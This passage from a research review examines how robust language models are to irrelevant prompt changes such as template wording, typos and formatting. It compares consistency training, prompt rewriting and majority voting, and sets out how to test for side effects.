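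Across 11 datasets, agreement between templates rose by 11.6 points on average, and the F1 score, a measure of correct labelling, rose by 8.9. But the original model's majority labels were often wrong, with an F1 score of only 59.5, and on three datasets training raised agreement with almost no gain in correctness.

| Dataset | Agreement | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| CB (whether a text implies a statement) | 46.7% → 50.3% | 31.7 → 31.8 |
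| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3% → 75.2% | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning twice) | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |

On WiC, the model was already consistent but rarely right, and training made it slightly more of both.

Hejabi and colleagues also tested new templates without changing the task, which the thesis didn't do. They trained the model on 5 or 10 templates of a dataset and tested it on 5 others. Across four datasets, training generally improved both correctness and agreement on the new templates, and using more training templates usually helped more. Together with Sadrieh's results, this suggests that robustness spreads more easily to new wordings of a familiar task than to new tasks. But the two studies used different models and methods, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

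### Kinds of change absent from training

Most of this work trains and tests on the same kind of change. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They altered the documents' style, source, sentence order, format or metadata, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the correct answer with both the original and the altered documents.

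On one benchmark, the share of answers whose correctness stayed the same after a change of style rose from 10% to 96.5%. The share started low because the researchers had built the benchmark from cases on which models were unstable. On a second benchmark, with new questions and documents from the open web, the average share across the five kinds of change rose from 92.4% to 94.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 96.0% with preference training. The benefit extended to new documents, but both benchmarks used the same kinds of change as the training data.

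The original 2024 study of CoIN by Yan and colleagues provides better evidence. According to Hejabi and colleagues, Yan's team trained models on paraphrased instructions and tested them on instructions with typos, replaced words or random strings at the end. These models were 2.5% more accurate on average than models given further instruction tuning without the contrastive penalty. This shows that training on one kind of change can make models somewhat more robust to others, but the gain is small and the models are old.

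Sadrieh's thesis doesn't add to this evidence because it covers only changes to the templates, not human errors such as typos. But its result on new tasks fits the explanation that brittleness comes partly from gaps in the training data, since training helped most when the test resembled that data.

### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can also remove irrelevant changes from a prompt before it reaches the model, without changing the model. A short program could replace commas and semicolons between options with line breaks and write all labels in the style of "A)". Prompts that differed only in these ways would then be identical, and any remaining variation in the answers would be due to chance. But the program works only for formats it recognizes, and it can't standardize wording.

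A language model can rewrite a wider range of prompts. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on three classification tasks with two older models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. They altered only the instruction, for example by changing "Evaluate" to "Evaluane", and searched for the edits that hurt performance most. They then gave a model examples of repaired instructions and asked it to repair the altered one, up to five times.

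The table shows what share of their accuracy on clean instructions the models lost after the edits. The fourth row gives the result of training that brings the hidden states for clean and damaged instructions closer together.

| Remedy | Edited letters | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Repeated rewriting | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Repeated rewriting by a model trained for it | 3.0% | 7.2% |
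| Aligned hidden states | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Voting over several rewrites | 3.7% | 13.0% |

Rewriting removed about 80% of the loss from edited letters but only 28% of the loss from replaced words. A misspelled word is usually still recognizable, while a replacement can be a real word with the wrong meaning. Training the rewriting model reduced the loss from replaced words but doubled the loss from edited letters. Its training pairs came partly from PromptBench, a library of altered prompts that also supplied the test instructions, so we can learn little from this comparison about unfamiliar changes.

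Agrawal and colleagues also tried replacing words to make the instruction more probable according to a language model, though a more probable instruction isn't necessarily the one the user meant. This increased the losses to 11.0% for instructions with edited letters and 18.2% for instructions with replaced words.

Rewriting can also change the task, as when a spelling corrector removes the errors from a proofreading exercise. A rewriter is also likely to miss a mistake that leaves a normal sentence, such as omitting "to" from "the price rose to 20 dollars".

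### Voting over variants

Another remedy is to ask the model several variants of a question and take the majority answer. Suppose there are two options and five variants, each with a 70% chance of a correct answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least three correct answers is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 83.7%

If errors on the five variants were independent, a majority vote would raise accuracy from 70% to about 84%. But the same model answers all five variants, so a fact it doesn't know can make all five answers wrong. Suppose it always answers 60% of the questions correctly, always answers 20% incorrectly and guesses on the other 20%, with a 50% chance of being right each time. Its accuracy on each variant is still 60% + 10% = 70%. The vote's accuracy is also 70%, because a majority of five such guesses is right half the time.

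Voting can make results worse, because it reinforces whichever answer the model tends to give. If the model has a 40% chance of answering each variant of a question correctly, a majority vote over five variants is right only about 32% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues found that voting recovered about half of the performance lost to edited letters and a quarter of that lost to replaced words. They generated the variants for voting by rewriting the damaged instruction, so a misreading in one rewrite could appear in the others.

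Voting over five variants also takes five times as many runs per question. Rewriting the instruction can take less compute when thousands of questions share it, because the developer needs to repair it only once.

### Costs and retesting

A method that makes a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes can also make it less accurate on clean prompts. Agrawal and colleagues found that all their methods made a negligible difference on clean instructions, because none of the methods changed a clean instruction much. The effect of training is harder to predict, since it changes the model for every prompt. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that putting all the templates for a question into the same batch narrowed the spread of scores across templates mainly by lowering the score on the best one.

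Training a model to ignore small changes could also teach it to ignore changes that matter. If an augmentation program deletes "to" from the price example but keeps the old answer, it teaches the model that the two sentences mean the same thing. Training variants therefore need the same meaning checks as test variants. CoIN offers some protection, because it also pushes apart prompts that share an instruction but have different answers.

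Hejabi and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in the hidden states. On RTE, a dataset where the model judges whether one text implies another, the distance between the two classes rose from 0.028 to 0.032 after training, while examples within a class moved closer together. The model therefore hadn't merged the two classes. This doesn't show whether it would still notice a single changed word. Testing that requires edits that reverse the correct answer.

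To find out whether a model has learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general or only the kinds it was trained on, developers need to keep at least one kind out of training. Before and after training, they can test the model on clean prompts, the kinds of change used in training, the excluded kind, and edits that should change the answer. Here is an invented result for a model trained on typos and new separators.

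| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean questions | 85% | 84% |
| Flips caused by new typos, above the noise floor | 12% | 3% |
| Flips caused by unrelated text, above the noise floor | 10% | 9% |
| Accuracy when "closest" becomes "farthest" | 80% | 72% |

Training has made this model's answers much less sensitive to typos, but unrelated text still affects them almost as much as before. The model also now fails more often to change its answer when a word reverses the question. Testing with typos alone would not have revealed either problem.
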